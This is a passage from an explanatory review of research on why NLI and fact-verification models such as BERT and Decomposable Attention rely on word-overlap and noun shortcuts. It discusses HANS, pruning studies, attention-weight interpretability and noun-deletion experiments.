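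However, the tree-based SPINN, trained on the same data, did somewhat better than ESIM on two of the three rules. For example, it correctly rejected the inference from "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" to "The athletes saw the author" 20% of the time, compared with 3% for ESIM. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the rules, which a model with the right structure can use.

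The inference is reasonable, but the effect is small. SPINN still got four in five of the "or" pairs wrong. It also wrongly rejected 11% of the matching "and" pairs, where the hypothesis does follow, while ESIM rejected almost none. So perhaps half of SPINN's advantage on "or" comes from answering "entailment" less often.

Giving a model explicit structure may not stop it from relying on word overlap. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models trained on graphs of who did what to whom instead of sentences. It reports that they favoured entailment on HANS even more than models trained on text, and suggests that they had learned to match symbols shared by the premise and hypothesis graphs. This is weak evidence, because the paper's description of the result contradicts itself at one point and the explanation is untested.

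The training data seem to be the main cause of the overlap rule in any model that represents word order. The architecture affects how much a model learns from the few exceptions. BERT's modest lead on HANS could come from either its design or its pretraining, since the other three models had no pretraining of this kind.

### One hundred runs of the same training

If MNLI provides so little evidence about word order, chance should strongly influence what a model learns about it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues tested this by training BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data, differing only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

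The table gives accuracy in percent. The HANS rows cover only the pairs that break each rule.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

Any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI pairs on average, but on the overlap pairs in HANS, one run could be right eleven times as often as another. The 16% score in the original HANS study was below average within this wide range. We therefore learn little from comparing two architectures on a single run each.

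Some failures occurred in every run. No run scored above 4% on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers." All 100 runs also mislabelled an MNLI pair whose premise says that Ca'daan "left Whitebelly in Fena Dim and borrowed Gray Cloud from his uncle" and whose hypothesis says that he borrowed Whitebelly. As with the passives, a model has to notice that the names have switched roles.

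McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that are equally good for MNLI, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these low points using the same 100 models. They took two trained models, A and B, and blended their weights:

blended weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

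As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from B to A. Juneja and colleagues measured the MNLI loss along this line for blends of the five models that scored best on the HANS overlap pairs and the five that scored worst. The loss stayed low between two good models and between two poor ones, but it tended to rise and then fall between a good model and a poor one. So the two kinds of model lie in separate low-loss regions, with a ridge of higher loss between them.

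Juneja and colleagues then grouped the models by the height of the ridges between them. This grouping used only MNLI loss, yet it predicted accuracy on the HANS overlap pairs well. The steepness of the loss around a model predicted this accuracy poorly, although many researchers have linked it to generalisation.

Models in the larger region handled the overlap pairs better than those in the smaller region, but tended to do worse on the constituent pairs, where the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. They apparently use grammar but treat any complete clause in the premise as entailed. Models in the smaller region behave more as if word order didn't matter.

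Longer training may not move a model from one region to the other. Juneja and colleagues tracked this over time on a different task, judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Models near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger region, while those deep inside either region moved further in. However, the two groups of MNLI models also differ somewhat in their ordinary MNLI accuracy, so the regions may not reflect out-of-domain behaviour alone.

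The good and poor models differ mainly in their last layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 models and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining a good model to a poor one barely reduced MNLI accuracy until more than three quarters of the layers came from the first model, so the two kinds of model evidently compute much the same things up to that depth.

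### Nine heads that every subnetwork keeps

These comparisons are between separately trained models. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) looks for different solutions inside a single model. It mainly studies attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. The BERT model it uses has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers.

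Their method, pruning, removes parts of a trained network and keeps a smaller one, called a subnetwork. It works as follows.

1. Train BERT on MNLI, then freeze all its weights.
2. Give each head, and each of the layers that process words individually, a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep).
3. Adjust these numbers so that the subnetwork's predictions stay as close as possible to the full model's, while a penalty pushes it towards a target size.
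4. Round each number to 0 or 1, and replace the output of every removed part with its average over the training data.

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated this with 12 random seeds for each target size. In practice, the method only ever removed heads.

With half of the parts removed, the 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI but differed greatly on HANS. One scored 41.4% on subject-object swaps and 18.0% on clauses after "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks scored 74% to 76% on MNLI, compared with 83.3% for the full model, but almost all of them failed nearly every HANS case that breaks a rule. A network that follows the overlap rule can therefore score within 10 points of BERT on MNLI.

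Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, appeared in all 24 subnetworks. If pruning had picked heads at random, the expected number shared by just the 12 smaller subnetworks would be far below one. Four of the nine attend mostly to words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, which is what a model needs to detect overlap. Others attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the two texts.

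The core may have formed before the model was trained on MNLI. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork of a BERT model trained on the Quora questions, and five of them were also in the MNLI core. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have word-matching heads after pretraining, though they did not test this.

### Why removing the heads makes things worse

Removing these heads mostly made BERT less accurate on HANS, whereas it should have made BERT more accurate if the heads carried out only the overlap rule. The table gives the full model's accuracy in percent after Bhaskar and colleagues removed particular heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero. The last four columns cover HANS cases where a rule gives the wrong answer.

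| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Layer 2, head 5; layer 3, head 7; layer 4, head 0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

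Removing one head from layer 4 roughly halved accuracy on swaps and barely affected MNLI. Removing three core heads together cut accuracy on swaps by 83 points, more than the sum of their separate effects (76 points). The core's later heads had smaller and more mixed effects. BERT did better on the last two cases without head 10 in layer 10, but almost 2 points worse on MNLI.

The likely explanation is that word matching is a step in both the shortcut and the correct solution. To determine that "The president advised the doctor" does not follow from "The doctor advised the president", a model must first match each noun in one sentence with the same noun in the other, and then compare their roles. The later heads can't make this comparison without the matches from the core.

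The full model in this experiment scored 86.7% on swaps, higher than any of the 100 earlier runs. This may be partly because Bhaskar and colleagues trained for five passes through the data instead of three. Accuracy on MNLI levels off early, while accuracy on the harder HANS cases starts to rise much later.

### One solution built on another

This late improvement resembles grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training data and then, after much more training, suddenly starts getting new examples right. A common explanation is that the network contains two separate solutions, a large one that memorises and a small one that generalises, and that the small one eventually replaces the large one.

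Bhaskar and colleagues tested two predictions of this account on BERT, and both failed. The first was that subnetworks that generalise would use different parts of the network from those that don't, but both kinds shared the nine core heads. These heads were also present in subnetworks taken from BERT just before its HANS scores began to rise. The second was that the network would need fewer parts once the better solution took over. To test this, they found the smallest subnetwork that stayed within 3 points of the full model's accuracy. Its size hardly changed during training for MNLI, but it grew sharply for the harder HANS cases as accuracy rose.

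So BERT seems to learn word matching first and then add heads that use the result. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that good and poor models share their early layers, since the three core heads with the largest effects are all in layers 2 to 4. It is also compatible with the separate low-loss regions, because two runs can build different heads on the same early layers and end up in different regions.

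But the pruning method may have affected the result, because it selected subnetworks for imitating the full model, not for outperforming it. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) selected subnetworks for accuracy on sentence structures missing from the training data. In a small translation model, they found one that scored 91.4% on such sentences, against 47.0% for the whole model, so the rest of the network was evidently lowering its accuracy. Even this subnetwork relied partly on a method, learned early in training, that ignores syntax.

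The evidence from other encoders and language models is mixed. RoBERTa has 11 shared heads, and removing one lowered its accuracy on prepositional phrases from 93.2% to 73.9%, although most effects were smaller than in BERT. GPT-2, an early language model, fits the pattern less well, because removing some of its shared heads made it worse at clauses after "if", but removing others made it better, in one case raising accuracy from 47.4% to 57.6%. Bhaskar and colleagues think GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for predicting contradiction.

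### Do larger models work the same way?

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise by a different route. No one seems to have published a repeat of their NLI experiment at that size, so the evidence on larger models is indirect.

Size alone doesn't remove the problem. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 MNLI pairs. The best reached 87% to 89% on MNLI with two labels, but none averaged more than 62% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. A sample of 128 pairs will usually contain no exception to the overlap rule. The HANS results are overall scores, so they don't show whether the models were following the rule or guessing.

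Work on other tasks has found shortcuts that do compete with a correct solution. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer only 45% to 58% of the time, although adding "not" nearly always shifted their preferences in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues then blocked the later layers' attention heads from bringing in information from other words. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B and from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever starting layer worked best on the same prompts. Still, removing the shortcut helped here, whereas removing BERT's word-matching heads mostly hurt. *Failure by Interference* (2025) similarly attributes errors in closing brackets to faulty mechanisms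 that outweigh sound ones.

The difference may lie in what each shortcut does. The late heads in Zhou and colleagues' models push the output directly towards a wrong answer, so little else in the model depends on them. BERT's word-matching heads come early and supply information that later heads need. If so, whether a shortcut can be removed safely depends on its place in the computation, and one model could contain both kinds.

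There is also some evidence of shared cores in larger language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied circuits, the sets of connections a model uses for a task, and tested the connections shared across inputs of different frequency. This shared core recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in a model with 70 million parameters, but only 14% in one with 1.4 billion. The connections specific to one frequency band recovered no accuracy on their own in any model, so they appear to depend on the core, as in BERT.

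Components shared across tasks are not necessarily shortcuts, though. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components of Llama 3.2 3B that were used in all six tasks it examined, and only three of them were attention heads. Two of these heads attended to the words that mattered in each task. BERT's word-matching heads could be similarly general, especially as several of them also appeared in the model for Quora questions. If so, the overlap rule comes from how BERT uses the matched words when its later layers haven't learned to check their order.

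## What do attention and error analysis show about noun phrases?

The experiments on BERT's word-matching heads don't separate nouns from other words. Most of the evidence that nouns in particular matter comes from fact verification, where Suntwal and colleagues looked at which words Decomposable Attention, a much smaller network, weighted most when it answered incorrectly. How to interpret their result depends on what an attention weight does in that network.

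### How Decomposable Attention compares two texts

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, start from the idea that matching small pieces of two texts is often enough to judge entailment. In their example premise, Bob is in his room but "cannot sleep" because of the "thunder and lightning" outside. A reader can infer that "Bob is awake" by matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "awake" with "cannot sleep", and can reject "It is sunny outside" just by matching "sunny" with "thunder and lightning".

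The model represents each word by a vector (a list of numbers) from GloVe, a published collection in which words used in similar ways have similar vectors. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Let a₁, …, aₘ be the vectors of the m words in the claim, and b₁, …, bₙ the vectors of the n words in the evidence.

The first step is attending. A small network F transforms each vector, and the score for claim word i and evidence word j is the dot product of the two results:

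eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

For each claim word, the model converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then uses the weights to average the evidence vectors:

wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

βᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ

The result, βᵢ, is a blend of the evidence words that best match claim word i. The model also does the reverse, giving each evidence word j a blend of claim words, αⱼ.

The second step is comparing. Another network, G, receives each word together with its blend:

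uᵢ = G(aᵢ, βᵢ) and vⱼ = G(bⱼ, αⱼ)

The last step is aggregating. The model adds up the comparisons for each text, and a third network, H, turns the two sums into a score for each label:

label scores = H(Σᵢ uᵢ, Σⱼ vⱼ)

This model scored 86.3% on SNLI with 382,000 parameters, matching a recurrent model with 3.4 million.

Word overlap and noun identity can influence the label at different steps. Word overlap matters in the attending step, because a claim word that also occurs in the evidence can get a blend very close to its own vector. Noun identity can matter in the comparing step, because G receives the vector of the word itself. G can therefore learn to favour one label whenever that word is "Argentina", whatever the blend contains and even if "Argentina" receives almost no attention. A heavily weighted name also enters the blends of other words and can influence the label that way, but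 a high weight is more directly a sign of matching than of a learned link between a name and a label.

### Why a repeated noun can get a high weight

To rank the evidence words by attention, we need one number for each of them. The natural choice is to add up the weights that an evidence word gets from all the claim words:

attention received by evidence word j = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

The attention weights for each claim word sum to 1, so the totals received by the evidence words add up to m, the number of claim words. The average total for the n evidence words is m/n.

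The table applies this to five words from each text of the Singapore Airlines pair. All the weights are invented.

| Claim word | A380 | entered | October | Singapore | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Airlines | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Airbus | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| A380 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| entered | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
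| Total received | 1.59 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.30 |

The "Airbus" row, for example, comes from scores of 3, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 33.92, so the first weight is 20.09 ÷ 33.92 = 0.59.

The top three evidence words are "A380", "Airlines" and "Singapore", all nouns that also occur in the claim. "Entered" also occurs in both texts but ranks fourth because it gets little weight from the other claim words, whereas "A380" also gets weight from "Airbus".

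The equation for the scores explains why repeated words tend to do well. If a word x occurs in both texts, its score with its own copy is

F(x) · F(x) = |F(x)|²

where |F(x)| is the length of the transformed vector. Its score with a different word y is |F(x)| |F(y)| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two transformed vectors. So y can outscore x's own copy only if |F(y)| cos θ is greater than |F(x)|, which requires y to have the longer vector.

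This is as true of "the" as of "Singapore". But training can change the lengths, and making them greater for names can help the model predict the label. A match on "Singapore Airlines" suggests that the evidence is about the right company, while a match on "the" is almost uninformative. Such matches are especially useful in FEVER. Its annotators recorded no evidence for claims labelled "not enough information", so Thorne and colleagues supplied some for training, using either a sentence from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim or a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. A random sentence will hardly ever mention the person or company in the claim.

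Matching also works for names that have no pretrained embedding. The original version assigns each word missing from GloVe one of 100 random vectors and always uses that vector for the word, so a rare name still matches the same name in the other sentence. But many other rare words share its vector, which makes it hard for the model to link that one name to a label.

Parikh and colleagues list six SNLI pairs that the basic model got wrong, and these look like matching errors. In four, every noun in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and the model answered "entailment" each time. One has the premise "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello" and the hypothesis "The woman has her eyes open." Another has two women at a bar in the premise and three in the hypothesis. In the other two, the hypothesis contains a new noun, such as "penguins", and the model answered "neutral" when the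 correct label was "contradiction". Six hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, but Parikh and colleagues say the first is typical of many errors where the model misses the one word that separates the sentences.

### Which words the model weighted when it failed on news

Suntwal and colleagues wanted to know which words a model relies on, especially when it fails on text from a new domain. They trained Decomposable Attention on FEVER, using the FEVER organisers' code, and tested it on FNC. They then inspected its attention weights and counted the parts of speech of the heavily weighted words in the FNC items it got wrong.

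The model put most of its attention weight on nouns and noun phrases, especially named entities. The emphasis on named entities was stronger in the errors on FNC. Suntwal and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model depends on particular names and nouns, so they tried masking.

But the share of nouns is hard to interpret without knowing how many nouns the texts contain. In the evidence sentence about the A380, seven of the 21 words are nouns, or seven of 15 if we leave out words like "the" and "on". A model that spread its attention evenly over those 15 words would therefore give nouns nearly half of it.

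We would also need the same count for the items the model got right. If the model weights nouns just as heavily on those items, its attention to nouns is general and doesn't explain its errors.

It is also unclear which of the two cues the result supports. FEVER draws on about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, so the model may have learned labels for some of the famous names in FNC's headlines. For a name it never saw in training, it could only have carried over the label of a similar name with a similar vector. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from FEVER to look for matching names, because the random evidence sentences hardly ever contain the name in the claim. In FNC, matching names helps the model recognise unrelated articles, but not distinguish articles that confirm a story from those that deny it.

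### How a noun becomes a cue

A model can learn to predict a label from a particular noun only if the training data link the two. For example, Suntwal and colleagues found that 91% of the statements containing the phrase "American Author" had the same label, but they don't say which one.

How unusual this is depends on how common the label is in FEVER overall. The phrase raises the label's share to 91% from an average of 55% if the label is "supports", or from 20% (29,775 of the 145,449 training claims) if it is "refutes".

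Either rise may be less surprising than it looks, because the statements are not independent. Annotators wrote several claims about the subject of a single Wikipedia page and then paraphrased some of them, so a few pages about American authors could supply many of the statements. Suntwal and colleagues also presumably noticed this phrase because it was so lopsided, and some phrases out of thousands will be lopsided by chance.

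During training, an accidental link between the phrase and a label lowers the loss as well as a real one does. Each time the phrase occurs, training adjusts G and H so that the correct label scores higher for those words. Here, about nine in ten of the adjustments favour the same label. In those cases the evidence also points to the correct label, but the phrase is easier for the model to use because it is the same every time.

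A single phrase has almost no effect on accuracy in a dataset of this size. The example matters only if many names and phrases are similarly lopsided, and we can't infer that from the count for one phrase.

How researchers split the data affects whether such cues raise a model's test score. Thorne and colleagues put all the claims from each Wikipedia page into the same part of FEVER, so a link between one author's name and a label is mostly useless on the official test set. The phrase "American author" can still help because it applies to many pages. Suntwal and colleagues made their development set by splitting the training claims at random. Claims about the same person can then fall on both sides of the split, so a model can score higher by memorising the label that goes with the name.

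A link between a name and a label can also reverse over time. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted names in posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, that were labelled real or fake. The task is different, because the classifier judges a single post without any evidence, but names are the same kind of cue. Of the 29 posts from 2010 to 2017 that mention Donald Trump, 3% were fake, compared with 67% of the 144 such posts from 2018. For Lionel Messi, the share of fake posts rose from none of eight to 89% of 95. For Hong Kong, it fell from 73% to 27%.

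The overall share of fake posts changed much less, from 25% to 20%. A model that had learned to call every post about Trump real would have been wrong about roughly 96 of the 144 posts from 2018. Zhu and colleagues' counts come from the data, so they show what a model could learn but don't establish that any particular model learned it.

### Argentina, Clinton and the U.S.

We can check whether a model uses such a link by seeing whether its errors follow it. *Towards the Necessity for Debiasing Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Panenghat, Suntwal and colleagues, 2020) lists three news headlines that Decomposable Attention labelled wrongly when trained on ordinary text but correctly when trained on masked text. For each headline, it gives the words that received the most attention and how often the name occurs with two of the labels.

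| Name | Correct label | Predicted label | How often the name has each label | Words with most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Discuss | Disagree | Disagree 54.78%, discuss 45.22% | n't, n't, Argentina |
| Clinton | Disagree | Agree | Agree 63.15%, disagree 36.85% | fired, Clinton |
| U.S. | Discuss | Agree | Discuss 82.35%, agree 17.65% | U.S. |

Panenghat and colleagues suggest that the bias of each name may have led to the wrong prediction for three headlines: "Did Argentina's President adopt a jewish baby to stop it from becoming a werewolf?", "Trump fired Comey over mishandling of Clinton emails" and "U.S. confirms authenticity of second journalist beheading video".

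This fits two of the three cases. "Argentina" occurs more often with "disagree" and "Clinton" with "agree", and the model predicted those labels. The third case does not fit, because "U.S." occurs far more often with "discuss", which is the correct answer, but the model predicted "agree".

Two out of three is weak support, because a model choosing between two labels at random would match the majority half the time. The shares are also incomplete, since each pair adds up to 100% and leaves out the other two of the four labels. They may also come from very few items. For example, 14 headlines with one label and three with the other would give the figures for "U.S."

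Label frequency in the training data explains all three errors, since each time the model wrongly predicted a label that is more common there than the correct one. Panenghat and colleagues report that the training data were 55.05% agree, 20.43% disagree, 4.14% discuss and 20.37% unrelated. These figures match FEVER, with its "not enough information" claims divided between discuss and unrelated, so the model was presumably trained on FEVER and tested on FNC headlines.

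The origin of the name shares matters too, and Panenghat and colleagues don't state it. If the shares come from FEVER, we should compare them with the label frequencies there. Among all FEVER claims labelled agree or disagree, agree makes up

55.05 ÷ (55.05 + 20.43) = 72.9%

For "Clinton" it makes up only 63.15%, so the name would be evidence for "disagree", the correct label. The same is true of "Argentina", since "disagree" makes up 83.2% of all claims labelled "disagree" or "discuss" but only 54.78% of those with the name. All three names would then be evidence for the correct label.

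The shares more likely come from FNC, since "discuss" is so rare in FEVER that 82.35% for "U.S." would be very strange. But then a model trained on FEVER never saw those headlines and could not have learned from them. The name-bias explanation works only if the model was trained on FNC. In that case, "Argentina" would be a good candidate for such a bias, because few FNC pairs are labeled "disagree", but "U.S." would still be a counterexample.

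Negation is another possible cause of the Argentina error. Two of the three words with the highest attention weights are "n't", and in FEVER, negation is associated with the "refutes" label, which corresponds to "disagree". A model that reacted to negation would make this error even if it ignored "Argentina".

The model trained on masked text answered all three correctly, yet it still gave high weights to the tags that replaced the names. Its top words include the location tag for the Argentina headline and a person tag for the Clinton headline, and the location tag is its only top word for the U.S. headline. These tags don't identify the country or person, so a noun can evidently draw attention even when its identity is hidden. This again fits matching, because the tags still show that the same name occurs in both texts.

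### How much attention BERT gives to names

Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021), in *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, made a similar comparison between two BERT models. One was trained on ordinary text. The other, the student, was trained on text with tags in place of names, while also learning to imitate the predictions of a teacher model trained on ordinary text. In the ordinary model, 15.60% of the attention went to named entities, while in the student, 7.44% went to the tags.

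Mithun and colleagues also list the ten words with the highest weights in each model, leaving out very common words such as "the". For the ordinary model, these were "Apple", "year", "Rivers", "said", "Islamic", "State", "according", "says", "Watch" and "report". Half of them look like parts of names from a few news stories. The student model's list was "year", "said", "country", "person", "according", "organization", "news", "Islamic", "engineer" and "actor". Mithun and colleagues see the names in the first list as a sign of possible overfitting, since a particular name shouldn't matter for checking a fact.

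But five of the student's ten words are types of entity, so entities are about as prominent in its list as in the ordinary model's. The student gives high weights to "person" and "country", while the ordinary model gives them to particular names. The lists may also partly reflect how often each word occurs. If Mithun and colleagues added up the weights over the whole dataset, a name from a heavily covered story would rank high even if it got a typical weight each time.

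Attention weights also mean different things in BERT and Decomposable Attention. As Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021) explain in *Students Who Study Together Learn Better*, Decomposable Attention encodes each text separately and then matches words between them, while BERT joins the two texts and lets each word attend to all the others. Some of the 15.60% could therefore be attention between words of the same text, such as "said" and the name of the person who said it. BERT's figures also come from only one of its 144 attention heads, the last one in the last layer, and the heads that match words between the texts are mostly elsewhere.

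The 15.60% would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of the words are names. If a model spread its attention evenly, the share of attention on names would equal their share of the words. In the evidence about the A380, "A380", "Singapore" and "Airlines" are three of the 21 words, or 14%. If that sentence is typical, 15.60% is hardly more than an even share.

The drop to 7.44% may be partly because masking shortens the text. Masking replaces a name like "Mark Zuckerberg" with a single tag, so names take up a smaller share of the words. Suppose names make up 15.6 of every 100 words and each name has two words. After masking, the tags are 7.8 of the remaining 92.2 words, or 8.5%. If attention were spread evenly across words, the share on names would fall from 15.6% to 8.5% without the model having learned anything different. The real figures depend on how BERT splits names and tags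 into smaller pieces, and on which pieces Mithun and colleagues counted.

The entity tagger also misses some names. In Mithun and colleagues' example, "Forbes" stays in the masked text. The student's 7.44% excludes attention to such names because it covers only the tags. A fair comparison would include that attention and divide each model's share of attention by the share of its text made up of names or tags.

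## Do the models really depend on the nouns?

Unless a high attention weight means that a word influenced the label, the attention counts don't show that models depend on nouns. Three pairs of researchers tested this assumption in 2019 and disagreed about whether it holds.

### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights on text classification, question answering and SNLI, mainly in recurrent networks. In these networks, the weights set how much each word's vector contributes to an average, which a final layer turns into a label.

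They first ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. The other used deletion, which measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On SNLI, attention had an average correlation of 0.36 to 0.42 with the gradient ranking, depending on the label, and 0.43 to 0.44 with the deletion ranking.

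Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the output, even when the network had put most of its weight on one word. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste", but they found others that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction. They concluded that attention weights should not be presented as the reason for a prediction.

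In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the label changed. In networks that weight whole sentences, zeroing the largest weight changed the label for only about 9% to 14% of texts. They also removed items one after another until the label changed. This usually took fewer removals when they ranked the items by gradient than when they ranked them by attention weight.

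Serrano and Smith suspected that the encoder, the part of the network that processes the text before the attention layer, was partly responsible. A recurrent encoder mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, so other vectors may still contain information about "waste" after that word is removed. In networks with no encoder, the label changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did.

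Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing those weights afterwards, separately for each text, doesn't produce a network that anyone could have trained. They ran four experiments on two-label classification.

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so attention was hardly needed there and such data can't settle the dispute.
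- They retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one medical dataset they varied a good deal, which makes the altered weights found by Jain and Wallace look less remarkable.
- They trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different weights. This worked, but the weights differed less than when Jain and Wallace altered them text by text.
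- They gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the copying network. The original weights evidently contain real information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the network did. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that anyone who wants faithful ones should be cautious given their results. The noun finding is a claim about why models fail, so it requires a faithful explanation.

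Later work has not settled whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers should find out which input words matter by using methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, says the debate is unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

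### Does the dispute apply to Decomposable Attention?

None of these experiments used Decomposable Attention, the network that produced the original noun finding. Jain and Wallace explicitly left it out, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left NLI to future work.

Attention weights may be more informative in Decomposable Attention, which has no recurrent encoder, so each weight at least refers to the word it is attached to. When Jain and Wallace replaced their recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on SNLI rose to between 0.53 and 0.59.

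But in Decomposable Attention, a word with zero weight can still change the label through the comparing step, whereas in the networks that Jain and Wallace tested, it drops out of the average. The total attention a word receives is therefore a poor measure of its influence in Decomposable Attention, whether or not it is a good measure in other networks.

### Gaps in the noun counts

The counts would be incomplete even if attention showed exactly which words a model relies on. Suntwal and colleagues examined the errors of a model trained on FNC and tested on FEVER (the earlier description reversed the two datasets). They kept only the errors that a FEVER-trained model avoided, and from these took the words that were among the first model's top three by attention but not among the second's. Most were nouns, and 43.10% of the noun phrases were named entities.

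Leaving out the words that both models weighted heavily is only a partial control, because it doesn't show how many nouns to expect. Suppose nouns fill 70% of the top three places in both models. About 70% of the words on which the models differ would then also be nouns, even though neither model favours nouns more than the other. Besides the baselines already mentioned, a fair test would need the same count for words that only the FEVER-trained model weighted heavily.

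The BERT figures, which come from one head in the last layer, have a further problem. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that a surprisingly large amount of BERT's attention goes to the marker that separates the two texts, apparently as a way for a head to do nothing. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that, in the last layer of fine-tuned models, the position BERT uses to predict the label attends most to the separating marker on most tasks and to punctuation on the rest, which included an entailment task.

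Mithun and colleagues left such markers out of their list of top words, but the 15.60% they report for named entities appears to be a share of all attention, including attention to markers. If half of the head's attention went to markers, names would receive about 31% of the attention that goes to words, probably well above an even share. We can learn little from the percentage without knowing how much attention the markers received.

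### Removing the nouns

A more direct test is to delete the nouns and see how much accuracy falls. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) did this to MNLI in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. Their token counts imply that nouns make up about a quarter of the text. When BERT was trained on ordinary MNLI, its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 69.8% on test pairs without nouns. It still correctly labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction.

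On ANLI, deleting the nouns lowered accuracy more. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first round, and to 36.0% and 32.4% on the other two, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

They also deleted nouns from the training data and tested BERT on intact pairs. It scored 80.7%, only 3 points below normal. This BERT could not have learned from MNLI that a particular noun goes with a particular label, so a high score on MNLI evidently doesn't require those associations. A model trained with the nouns left in may still use them.

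In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with RoBERTa on eight language tasks. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 72.9% on MNLI and from 94.6% to 87.3% on judging the sentiment of film reviews. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 64.1 to 17.8.

Guessing the missing nouns may explain some of RoBERTa's success, but probably not most of it. On a paraphrase dataset, it guessed a hidden noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but only 14.7% when the other nouns were missing too.

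### How much performance survives in newer models

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments with eight large language models. They ran four themselves: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. They accessed the other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, through a hosting service. They also tested fine-tuned encoders for comparison.

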